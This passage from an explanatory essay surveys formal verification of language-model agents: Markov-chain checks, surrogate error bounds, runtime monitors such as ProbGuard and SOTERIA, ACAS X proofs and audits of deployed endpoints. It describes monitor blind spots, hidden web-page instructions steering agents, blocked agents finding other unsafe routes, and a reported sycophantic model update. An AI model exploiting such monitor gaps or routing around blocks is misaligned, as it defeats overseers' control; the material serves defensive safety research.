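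3. The tool looks up which states can follow that action and adds them to the chain with their probabilities.
4. It repeats this for every new state until none are left, then passes the chain to Storm.

The result applies to the language model, prompt and parser together, without a surrogate. The parser may substitute a default action if it can't interpret an answer.

One of the tasks, Frozen Lake, is a 4 × 4 grid of ice with four holes. The agent starts in one corner and tries to reach the opposite one. It moves in the direction it chose only a third of the time, and otherwise slips to one side or the other. The prompt lists the holes, the goal and these rules. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb tested five open models small enough to run on an ordinary computer, and compared them with a network trained for the task by reinforcement learning:

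| Policy | Probability of falling into a hole | States reached |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0.98 | 17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 17 |
| Gemma 3n | 0.96 | 17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.96 | 17 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 4 |
| Trained network | 0.18 | 14 |

Mistral's perfect score is misleading because the requirement was only to avoid the holes, which an agent could do by standing still. Mistral's chain has four states and ten transitions, which is what results if the model always answers UP. The agent would then slide back and forth along the top row without falling in. It could not reach the goal, because any route there crosses at least seven squares and the chain has only four states.

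Such a result holds for the running system under three conditions. The model must always give the same answer to the same prompt, which Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb ensured by fixing the random seeds. Many services choose words at random, and even those that don't can give different answers because rounding can vary with the number of requests processed together. The model must also have no memory, so that each answer depends only on the current state. Finally, the environment must be known and small. The largest chain the researchers completed had 691 states. The DeepSeek model, which reasons at length before answering, took over four hours on the 17 states of Frozen Lake and exceeded a five-hour limit on a stock-trading task.

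Most deployed agents remember what has happened, so every tool result puts them in a new state. If each call can return ten different results, there are 10²⁰ possible histories after 20 calls, too many to query even with a faster language model.

### Fitting a surrogate to recorded behaviour

A surrogate can be built from only a sample of the agent's decisions. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained decision trees to imitate neural networks that play simple games. A decision tree maps each state to an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, which makes it much easier to analyse than a network.

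In a simplified version of Pong, the player moves a paddle to stop a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. The network played perfectly in 50 trial games, and so did a tree with only 31 nodes. But an automatic solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle oscillates and may miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues corrected the tree's choice in that region and then proved that the corrected tree never loses.

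The original network did not fail from that position, but the researchers could not tell whether it would fail from others. So neither the counterexample nor the later proof applied to the network. This did not matter to them, because they meant to run the tree in place of the network.

No decision tree can replace a language model agent, so later tools leave the agent in service and use the surrogate to monitor it. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a prototype that records an agent's tool calls, assigns them to states that a developer has defined, and counts how often one state follows another. It keeps updating a Markov decision process from these counts while Storm recalculates quantities such as the chance of success. For example, after forming a hypothesis about a bug, an agent that repairs software might search the code 75% of the time and look for similar function calls 25%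 of the time. If the expected number of remaining steps becomes very high, the agent is probably repeating itself, and an operator can stop it. Koohestani acknowledges that such monitoring cannot prove anything about paths the agent has not taken.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, use a learned Markov chain to intervene before something goes wrong. They describe each situation by a few facts, such as whether the stove is on, whether a household agent is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. In their example, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off turned it on in 31 of 184 recorded transitions, so the chain gives this a probability of about 17%. While the agent runs, the monitor looks up the probability that it will stay safe from its current state and steps in if that falls below a threshold. In a simulated household, with a threshold of 0.9, the results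 were:

| Intervention | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Add a warning to the agent's prompt | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop the agent | 2.60% | 10.42% |

The monitor is evidently useful, but this doesn't show that its probabilities are accurate. In tests with a driving simulator, it flagged no safe runs at a threshold of 0.3, 75% of them at 0.5, and all of them at 0.7. Wang and colleagues attribute these false alarms mainly to the strictness of the higher thresholds and partly to errors in the learned chain.

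They also calculated how many recorded runs are needed for 95% confidence that the chain's safety probability is within 0.1 of the true one. For the household agent, this ranges from 530 to about 100,000 runs. They used 30 per task because they wanted to test the monitor with a realistic amount of data, not to certify the chain. Even with the full number of runs, the error could be as large as ten percentage points, far too large to support a claim that the agent fails in 0.1% of runs.

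So many runs are necessary because small errors in a chain's probabilities can greatly change the result. In the folder example, suppose the quick policy's true probability of still working after a step is 0.95 instead of 0.90, and its probability of losing a file is still 0.01. The probability of eventually losing one is then 0.01 ÷ 0.05, or 20%, instead of 10%. The effect is extreme in driving, where the car stays in the same abstract state more than 99.9% of the time. For the driving chains, Wang and colleagues settled for a weaker guarantee that needs between 185 and 1,016 runs.

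More runs cannot correct a poor choice of states. Suppose the stove is on and the agent has just left the kitchen. It might be on its way back, with a 2% risk of staying away too long, or starting another errand, with a 40% risk. If the recorded facts don't distinguish these cases and both are equally common, the chain gives a risk of 21% for each. A monitor that intervenes above 30% would not intervene in the dangerous case. Wang and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover errors of this kind. The chain is also built from runs without warnings, so it may not describe how an agent behaves just after receiving one.

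### How small disagreements add up

A proof that a surrogate rarely fails does not by itself show that the language model rarely fails. The margin argument for surrogates covered a single decision, but a run has many. If the model takes one action that the surrogate would not have taken, it can end up in situations that the surrogate would never have entered.

The total variation distance between two policies in a given situation is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of actions. If one policy deletes a file with probability 0.02 and the other with probability 0.03, and both otherwise wait, the distance is 0.01. Suppose that it never exceeds e. Over H steps, one can then limit the difference between the policies as follows:

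1. In any situation, the two sets of probabilities overlap by at least 1 − e. One can therefore draw an action for each policy in such a way that each has the right probabilities and the two actions are the same with probability at least 1 − e.
2. Let both policies act in copies of the same environment that respond identically to identical actions. As long as all their actions have matched, they face the same situation, and the next actions match with probability at least 1 − e.
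3. All H actions therefore match with probability at least (1 − e)ᴴ.
4. An event such as losing a file can happen in one copy and not in the other only if some action differed.

For any event within H steps, it follows that:

|P(event with the model) − P(event with the surrogate)| ≤ 1 − (1 − e)ᴴ

With e = 0.01 and H = 50, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.395. If Storm has proved that the surrogate fails in at most 0.1% of runs, we can conclude only that the language model fails in at most 39.6%.

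This caution is warranted because small differences at each step add up over a run. Suppose a surrogate never deletes the wrong file, while the language model has a 1% chance of doing so at each step. Their probabilities of deleting a wrong file at any step differ by only 0.01, yet the model deletes one in 39.5% of 50-step runs.

To conclude that the model fails in at most 1% of runs, the difference can be at most 0.9 percentage points:

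1 − (1 − e)⁵⁰ ≤ 0.009, so e ≤ 1 − 0.991^(1/50) ≈ 0.00018

By the rule applied earlier to Cedar's tests, if the surrogate and the model choose the same action in all n independent samples, we can be 95% confident that their rate of disagreement is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.00018 therefore requires roughly 16,700 samples (3 ÷ 0.00018) without a disagreement.

### Which samples count

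The derivation limits the largest difference in any situation, but samples can only measure an average. An average is enough if it is measured on states from the model's own runs, with every step number equally represented. The probability that the two policies disagree at least once in H steps is then at most H times their average rate of disagreement. Here that bound is 50 × 0.00018, which is again 0.9%. A rate measured on hand-written test cases does not give this bound, however many cases there are.

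The samples must also be independent, and 50 states from the same run are not. Comparing whole runs is more efficient. If the surrogate would have chosen the model's action at every step in about 330 independent runs, we can be 95% confident that the two disagree at least once in fewer than 0.9% of runs. With 50 states per run, this takes about 16,500 comparisons, but the agent only has to perform the task about 330 times.

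Someone who can do those runs could simply count failures instead. About 300 independent runs without a failure give 95% confidence that the model fails in fewer than 1% of runs, and this requires no surrogate, Markov chain or proof. A surrogate is worth the extra work mainly if there are many requirements to check, because the same comparison covers every event, or if operators want a warning during a run, which a count of past failures can't provide.

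If the model chooses its actions at random, matching samples are still valid evidence, but they may be impossible to get, because even two identical policies that each toss a coin between two actions will disagree half the time.

The bound also treats every disagreement as a possible failure, although most do no harm. Bastani and colleagues constructed a task in which a policy that makes one wrong choice receives no reward, while another that differs from the best policy at nearly every step receives almost the full reward. They therefore trained their trees mostly on critical states, where a wrong action greatly reduces the reward. They also drew training examples from states that the tree itself reaches, so that it would learn how to continue after a mistake. These methods produce better surrogates, but a proof could use them only if someone also showed which disagreements are harmless.

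### Memory, long contexts and updates

The derivation still works if a policy depends on the past, provided e limits the difference for every possible history. A Markov surrogate uses only the current state, whereas an agent usually receives a transcript of everything it has done so far. Suppose two copies of an agent are in the same state, but one was told forty messages ago never to delete anything. They will probably act differently, and the surrogate cannot match both.

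Long transcripts rarely repeat, so a sample from the first 50 steps is poor evidence about the 500th. The bound also weakens as runs get longer. An e of 0.00018 was small enough for 50 steps, but after 5,000 steps the bound permits a difference of about 59 percentage points.

Updating the model creates a new policy, and changing its standing instructions or tools can do so too. The old samples then describe an agent that is no longer in use. Continuous learning, as in AgentGuard, adapts slowly if it pools old and new data. Suppose the old version lost a file in 1% of 9,900 observed steps, and the new version loses one in 20% of the next 100. The pooled rate is (99 + 20) ÷ 10,000, or about 1.2%. Koohestani suggests combining the tool with learning methods designed for changing environments, which might shorten the delay.

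An attacker can break the assumptions without changing the agent. Hidden instructions on a web page can lead the agent into states that never occurred in ordinary runs, where the measured agreement between the agent and the simpler model is irrelevant.

### Verifying a replacement

These difficulties disappear if the verified policy is the one that runs. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, a follow-up to the Frozen Lake study, Gross (2026) had two large language models write out every weight of small neural networks, without any training. Storm then checked each network by the same state-by-state method. Any errors a language model makes in interpreting the task or counting matrix entries can't make the verification result false, because Storm calculates it from what the finished network does.

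In the main experiment, all 18 networks achieved the highest probability possible for any policy. On Frozen Lake, this meant reaching the goal 82% of the time.

A harder task required a taxi to complete two jobs and, until it had done so, never to carry a passenger with fewer than 4 units of fuel. One network met this requirement with probability 1, although it chose the best action in only 37.9% of states. The language model then edited the weights to correct the other choices, which raised accuracy to 98.4% but lowered the probability of meeting the requirement to 0. This can happen because errors matter only in states the taxi enters, and a single error on its route can make every run fail. After Storm detected the failure, one more edit fixed it.

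Each proof covers only the task in the model. Gross took six networks written for two taxi jobs and checked them on three jobs. Four were certain to complete the third job, and the other two never completed it. The largest task had 16,496 states, and the largest networks had two layers of 32 neurons. The method can therefore produce a controller for a well-defined task, but not one that could replace a general-purpose agent.

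### Verifying a plan and blocking bad calls

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) lets the language model keep making the decisions but verifies its plan. Before calling any tool, the agent writes the plan as a graph of steps and conditions. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, checks that each call meets the tool's stated requirements, that the plan can't get stuck and that every route through it obeys the rules. In one example, a plan to cancel a flight booking checks that the customer booked within the last 24 hours, but not whether any of the flights have been flown. Dafny rejects the plan, and the agent has to revise it before anything happens to the booking.

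This proof is about the plan. The agent receives the plan as guidance and may depart from it, so a monitor also compares every proposed tool call with the specifications and blocks any call that would violate them. He and colleagues added these components one at a time and counted violations in 50 airline tasks:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 27 |
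| Verified plan | 10 | 24 |
| Verified plan built from reusable parts | 12 | 22 |
| The same, with the monitor | 0 | 0 |

Verifying the plan prevented few violations because the agent did not have to follow the plan. The monitor prevented the rest by restricting what the agent could do, whatever its policy. ModelPlex can protect a water tank from an unverified controller in the same way.

The full system had no violations across 207 tasks and four language models, but this was nearly guaranteed because He and colleagues counted violations of the same specifications that the monitor enforces. The success rates are more informative. With Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% under the best competing method, but at more than twice the average cost per task. On a harder benchmark of long office and programming tasks, it completed only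 18.6%.

Blocking unsafe actions without offering an alternative often leaves an agent unable to finish its task safely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies. In one of them, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Soteria's verified plan gives a blocked agent another way to continue, which probably explains much of its advantage. The evidence is still thin. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of the field's nine main claims their lowest certainty rating, and they completed their review before Soteria appeared.

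A monitor can forbid an action but cannot make the agent perform one. One benchmark requires the agent to read back every file it writes. Soteria therefore checks in advance that the plan includes this step and, at the end, that the agent has done it.

Some rules depend on facts that only a fallible detector can supply, such as whether a message contains personal data. Suppose two detectors each miss 1% of the messages that do. If their errors are independent, 0.01% of those messages get past both, but if they miss the same ones, 1% do. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues calculate upper limits on the probability of a violation that hold however the errors are related (*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, 2026).

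Soteria's guarantee also depends on accurate descriptions of the tools and on specifications that express the intended rules. A language model drafted the specifications, and He and colleagues then spent a few hours per benchmark checking them by hand. When they later audited their results, they found that some specifications were wrong and others were missing.

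## What if the model of the world or the written rule is wrong?

Dafny could not have caught Soteria's faulty specifications, because it checks plans against those specifications and has no access to what the airline intended. A proof about code also cannot show that the system's surroundings behave as the formal model assumes. Both problems grow as AI systems act more freely, because more of the world then affects whether an action is safe.

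### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose describing the surroundings mathematically as well. They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components:

- A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
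- A verifier shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, either with a proof or with an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

One can check a rule against steering angles above 30 degrees by looking at the output alone, but checking a rule against hitting pedestrians requires a world model, because the danger of an angle depends on the road, the tyres and the people nearby.

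The verifier can check each output before it takes effect, so nobody has to understand the AI model that produced it. But the world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues expect engineers to write these models by hand for controlled settings, such as aircraft control. For systems that deal with people or whole economies, they expect AI to write or learn much of the model, preferably in a form that experts can read.

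One argument against relying on testing alone is that conditions change. Suppose an autonomous car drives a million miles safely, and other drivers then get used to it and start driving more aggressively around it. The test result may no longer apply. But a proof that relies on a model of how those drivers behaved earlier has the same weakness.

### Has the problem only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, makes this objection more generally in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that the proposal has only moved the problem "around a bit", because someone must still show that the world model matches reality. He would rather put the effort into threat modelling, listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't.

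Dalrymple and colleagues reply that any strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world. A world model makes those beliefs explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. But threat modelling can also make assumptions explicit. The mathematics adds most when people agree on the assumptions but cannot work out by hand what follows from them.

Hatfield-Dodds's main example is a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should prove a sequence safe for humans before making it. He thinks this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Nobody has a model of the human body that can predict the effects of an arbitrary new sequence, or the measurements such a model would need to start from. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts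 about human cells.

Their paper contains two versions of the DNA idea, and the objection is much stronger against the more ambitious one. In that version, an AI system verifies that a sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set limit, which requires a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. The modest version is a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If experts supply a list of forbidden sequences, the proof is mostly about the software that compares each order with the list. It doesn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list.

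Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing because a planner only has to predict the results of the steps it takes, whereas a safety proof has to cover every outcome of every permitted action. The planner's model may also be unreadable to people.

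### Allowing for errors in the model

A guarantee can take some errors in the world model into account. Suppose the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step. If someone has proved that a policy is safe for n steps in the model, Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that it is safe in the real world with probability at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Small errors add up, as they do for surrogates. With ε = 0.001, the guaranteed probability falls to about 37% over 1,000 steps. The value of ε has to come from evidence about the world, but Dalrymple and colleagues themselves advise assuming that powerful AI will create unprecedented situations, for which past error rates are a poor guide.

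For human behaviour, they suggest a model that allows a whole set of actions instead of predicting one. Suppose a car will pass a point in 2 seconds and a pedestrian is 5 metres from that point. If the model allows any speed up to 2 metres per second, the pedestrian can cover at most 4 metres and the car may continue. If the model also allows running at 4 metres per second, the pedestrian could get there in time, so the car has to slow down. Allowing more actions makes the system more cautious, as does ModelPlex's allowance for disturbances.

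They also want a monitor that compares observations with the world model while the system runs, as ModelPlex does for the water tank, and hands control to a backup system if the two disagree. This works only for errors that become visible before they cause harm. A wrong prediction of a water level shows up within seconds, but a drug's side effects may take years to appear. Operators can also limit how long the AI system runs before someone has to verify it again, so the model only has to predict a short period.

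The two sides are closer than the title of the talk suggests. Dalrymple and colleagues, who thank Hatfield-Dodds for contributing to their paper, recommend combining guarantees with testing and other protections. Hatfield-Dodds also favours a mix of methods that includes formal verification. He welcomes using AI to write verified software but doesn't think it can replace work on the safety of AI models, because explicit programs won't match machine learning on some tasks.

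A narrower case for formal methods doesn't require a model of people or biology. Engineers can verify software that other defences depend on, such as remote-login programs and the barriers that confine an AI system. An attacker then has to look for something the specification omits, such as a side channel, which other layers of defence have to handle.

### What the ACAS X proof covers

Aircraft collision avoidance is a favourable case for a world model because the physics is well understood and the specification is clear. ACAS X, developed by the US Federal Aviation Administration, advises pilots to change or keep their vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. It is based on a huge table of scores computed from a Markov decision process.

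Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, considered the table too large to verify directly. They proceeded in three steps:

1. For each type of advice, they worked out a safe region, the positions and speeds from which following the advice prevents a near collision. A near collision means that the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.
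2. They proved with the theorem prover KeYmaera that no near collision occurs if all advice respects the safe regions and the pilot follows it.
3. They compared the safe regions with the table's advice at all 648,591,384,375 combinations of positions, speeds and previous advice for which the table determines an answer.

The proof assumes that ACAS X has exact data on the position and speed of both aircraft. It also assumes that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed, and that the pilot receiving the advice does not turn. The model assumes this pilot starts to comply within 5 seconds, with a vertical acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity. For advice that strengthens an earlier instruction, it assumes a response within 3 seconds and at least a third of gravity.

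A simple encounter shows how much the reaction time matters. Two aircraft at the same height approach each other head-on at a combined speed of 800 feet per second. ACAS X tells one pilot, who is flying level, to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. A quarter of gravity is about 8 feet per second squared, so if the pilot responds at once, the aircraft reaches that speed in about 3 seconds. From then on, its gain in height after t seconds is:

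25t − 25² ÷ (2 × 8) ≈ 25t − 39 feet

Gaining 100 feet takes about 5.6 seconds. The aircraft must still be more than 500 feet apart at that point, so the advice has to come when they are at least 5,000 feet apart. If the pilot flies level for 5 seconds before responding, the required distance is about 9,000 feet. If the pilot takes 8 seconds, a near collision could happen without contradicting the theorem.

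With an assumed delay of 3 seconds, 97.7% of the points in the comparison were either safe or had no provably safe alternative. The other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, were counterexamples, where different advice would have been provably safe. The 97.7% includes points where no available advice is provably safe, so it is not a safety rate. The comparison also counts every point equally, however rarely aircraft encounter it.

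### What the counterexamples were worth

Many counterexamples were not faults. ACAS X often holds back at first to avoid disturbing the pilot, then gives stronger advice if necessary, but the 2015 analysis judged each piece of advice as if the pilot would follow it forever. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore also accepted advice that a later instruction could still correct. This left between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, depending on the assumptions about the pilot. The lowest and highest counts are based on the same reaction times and differ only in the assumption about how hard the pilot might accelerate up or down.

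Some of the table's advice was clearly bad. In one example, an aircraft is climbing at 33 feet per second while another, 600 feet above it, descends at 25 feet per second. They will meet horizontally in 20 seconds. If both continue, they reach the same height after about 10 seconds, when they are still some 2,000 feet apart, and they are 560 feet apart vertically when they meet. But the table tells the first pilot not to climb. That aircraft then gains only about 68 feet before levelling off, while the other descends 500 feet:

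600 − 500 − 68 = 32 feet

If ACAS X does not change its advice in time, it causes a near collision that would not have happened otherwise. Its developers had independently found the same behaviour through simulation and were already correcting it. A similar counterexample in the 2015 paper prompted improvements in how the system estimates timing. The developers also used many of the other counterexamples as test cases for the full system.

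Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification. They checked the table only at its stored points, but in flight ACAS X interpolates between those points, so inside a cell it can give advice that is not the best choice at any of the cell's corners. The comparison also excluded the adjustments ACAS X makes in flight for nearby ground and for coordination with other aircraft. The theorem is therefore about the safe regions, and it covers ACAS X only where the system's advice falls within them.

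In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) later relaxed one of the main assumptions by letting the other pilot manoeuvre too, even unhelpfully. They proved that, under stated conditions, the pilot receiving the advice always has a manoeuvre that prevents a near collision. This covers more encounters but requires the pilot to choose the right manoeuvre, whereas the earlier theorem holds for every permitted way of following safe advice. It also needs a limit on the other aircraft's vertical acceleration, because nobody can guarantee an escape from a strictly more manoeuvrable aircraft.

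Rewriting a model does not remove its assumptions. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the original theorem to prove the system safe with a different formula for the safe region, but the new result still depends on the original assumptions about the aircraft.

### The UK programme turns to cybersecurity

David Dalrymple, the first author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, led a British programme to put such ideas into practice, to which the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

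In November 2025 the programme cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning. In an interview published by ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) reports that Nora Ammann has since taken over from Dalrymple.

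Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million to open-source tools for modelling and proof. It describes timely international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely than before and makes cybersecurity the first application. On the programme's web page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs under clearly stated assumptions about attackers. A separate team will attack each verified system.

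ARIA's stated reasons for this are the speed of AI progress, the growing threat of cyberattacks and the quicker feedback that software allows. They don't include the critics' objections, although the move looks like a concession, since the surroundings of a firewall are far easier to describe than a human body. Ammann still plans to move on to energy, transport and medical devices. For fields with uncertain causes, such as epidemiology, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness, much as Smith proposed in 1985.

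Ammann also expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will depend more and more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to audit.

### One rule, two formulas

Many specifications start as ordinary sentences. Suppose a company tells an agent, "Get approval before deleting files." To turn this into logic, a person or a language model first identifies the events it refers to, approvals and deletions, and then decides which tool calls count as each. For example, overwriting a file with blanks might or might not count as deleting it.

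The next step is to decide how the events are related. On a loose reading, one approval is enough for the whole run:

If the agent deletes a file at time t, it received an approval at some earlier time s.

On a strict reading, each deletion needs a new approval:

If the agent deletes a file at time t, it received an approval at some earlier time s and deleted nothing between s and t.

Both fit the sentence, but they give different verdicts:

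| What happens, in order | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Approve A, delete A | Allowed | Allowed |
| Delete A, approve A | Violation | Violation |
| Approve A, delete A, delete B | Allowed | Violation |
| Approve A, approve B, delete A, delete B | Allowed | Violation |
| Approve A, delete B | Allowed | Allowed |

Even if a verifier correctly proves that the agent satisfies the loose formula, the company could still lose file B without approving its deletion. The strict formula prevents this in the third row, but it also forbids the fourth row, where someone approved both deletions.

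An automatic solver can find such differences by searching for a run that satisfies one formula and violates the other. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to generate cases on which two candidate specifications differ. The company's staff can then decide whether approval for A should cover B, without reading any logic.

Comparing the formulas would not reveal the problem in the last row, because neither formula records which file the approval was for. Both allow the agent to delete a different file. A better specification requires an earlier approval for the same file, which gives the right verdict in all five rows. It may still need refinement, for example if approvals can expire or be withdrawn.

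Translating a formula back into English is not a reliable check either. Dalrymple and colleagues propose cycle-consistency training for translating mathematics, which trains a translator to recover the original statement after translating it into the other language and back. But both the loose and the strict formula could translate back to "Get approval before deleting files," which matches the original sentence even though at least one of the formulas is wrong.

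For some rules, even the English wording is too vague to settle disputed cases. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. People disagree about what counts as harm, and the effect of advice depends on who follows it. A measurable substitute, such as a ban on certain words, may work in normal conversations but fail once an AI system optimises against it. A conservative specification avoids having to define harm exactly by demanding more than safety requires. For the file agent, the simplest version would forbid all deletions, which is safe for the files but useless if the task is to tidy a folder.

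The chance of a translation error also grows with the number of rules. If a language model translates each rule correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in 40 rules is about 55%. People therefore have to check the translations, but they can miss mistakes, as with Soteria. Concrete cases like those in the table make checking easier, and a company can rerun them whenever someone changes a rule.

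## How can an assurance case cover the system in service?

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A company can write the right rules, prove that an AI model follows them, and then deploy a different system. If the argument relies on a proof, it also has to show that the system in service is the one the proof covers, and that it remains so.

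### What can change after an assessment

Engineers often quantize a model before putting it into service, storing its weights at lower precision to save memory and time. A compiler then translates the model's operations for a particular chip. The serving software groups requests and picks each token from the probabilities the model computes. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, note that system prompts (the provider's standing instructions), document retrieval, misuse filters and hardware can also affect a reply.

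Providers change deployed models on their own schedules, often without changing the public name. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users noticed that it had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. The name stayed the same, so researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier could not tell whether their results still applied.

OpenAI attaches a "system fingerprint" to some replies to identify the configuration that served the request. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt with the same settings 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names. The most stable name, a dated snapshot of GPT-4o, returned 37 different fingerprints, and the least stable returned 223. OpenAI has not published exactly what the fingerprint covers, so a new one may reflect only a different server.

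Noticeable changes in the replies themselves seem to be rarer. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers monitored 189 endpoints (the addresses to which programs send requests) hourly for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes at 29 of them. They deliberately ignored small shifts and could not confirm the changes, because the two providers whose answers they report would not share details.

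### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how three separate faults degraded replies from its Claude models in August and September 2025.

The first was a routing error. From 5 August, some short requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version with a much longer context. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing sent more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% were misrouted. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

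The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a few users who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.

The third began with a rounding problem. The model computed probabilities in 16-bit arithmetic, but the compiler converted some operations to 32-bit to save time. Different parts of the program could then compute different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token sometimes dropped out. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code to remove the cause and deleted the workaround, which had also been hiding a different bug. A fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.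 The errors could also depend on which operations ran beforehand or whether debugging tools were on.

A hash of the weights would not have revealed the second or third fault, because both were in the software around the network. A proof about the network would not have helped either, because even if the network always gave the right token the highest probability, the serving software could still have discarded that token.

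Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks and safety evaluations, and tries them on a small group first. Those checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and the evaluations were noisy. Privacy rules also kept engineers from seeing many of the conversations that had gone wrong. The symptoms differed between platforms, so users' complaints looked like random variation.

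Faults this rare are also hard to sample. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the chance that 200 independent test requests include at least one of them is:

1 − 0.992²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.80

The tester would then have to recognise one or two slightly worse replies among 200. The samples may also not be independent, because follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first. Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the production systems.

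### Auditing an endpoint from outside

Customers of another company's service can't inspect its servers, but if the model's weights are public, they can compare the endpoint's replies with those of a copy they run themselves. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected about ten replies per prompt from each source and counted how often two replies had the same token in the same position. If replies from different sources match less often than replies from the same source, the sources are probably not running the same model. In simulations, the test's median power (its probability of detecting a real difference) was 77.4%. In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, and testing each endpoint cost less than a dollar.

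In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that the same test was much weaker in harder conditions. Its power stayed below 20% when a smaller model ran with 8-bit weights. For a larger model, its power fell to about 5%, the test's false-alarm rate, when the provider used the 8-bit version for only a fifth of requests. Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to distinguish text from quantized and original models, but these were right about half the time, no better than guessing. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.

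Honest providers are also hard to audit, because they choose different sampling settings, repetition penalties and default system prompts. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes an audit designed to tolerate these differences. The auditor measures how improbable each reply is under a local copy of the claimed model, adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch, and counts the replies that are still improbable. With 200 requests per audit, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. When a different model wrote 10% of the replies, the audit detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But in one setting, where the substitute was an earlier version of the same model, the audit never detected it when it wrote 10% of the replies, and detected it only 7% of the time when it wrote 25%.

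An assurance case also depends on which versions of a model such an audit accepts as honest. The 26 endpoints included any that advertised 16-bit or 8-bit weights, so an endpoint could pass while running an 8-bit version that a proof about the 16-bit weights does not cover. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers, also warns against treating a pass as a certificate, because the test covers only the samples it used.

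An auditor who cannot see the weights can still compare an endpoint's replies with its earlier ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a cheap way to do this, tested on 131 endpoints, which first finds prompts that are especially sensitive to small changes in the model. It costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that uses only the replies. This suits an assurance case well, because an assessor mainly needs to know whether anything has changed since the assessment. The method does not protect against a provider that recognises the test prompts and makes the new system answer them as the old one did.

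### Evidence that needs the provider's help

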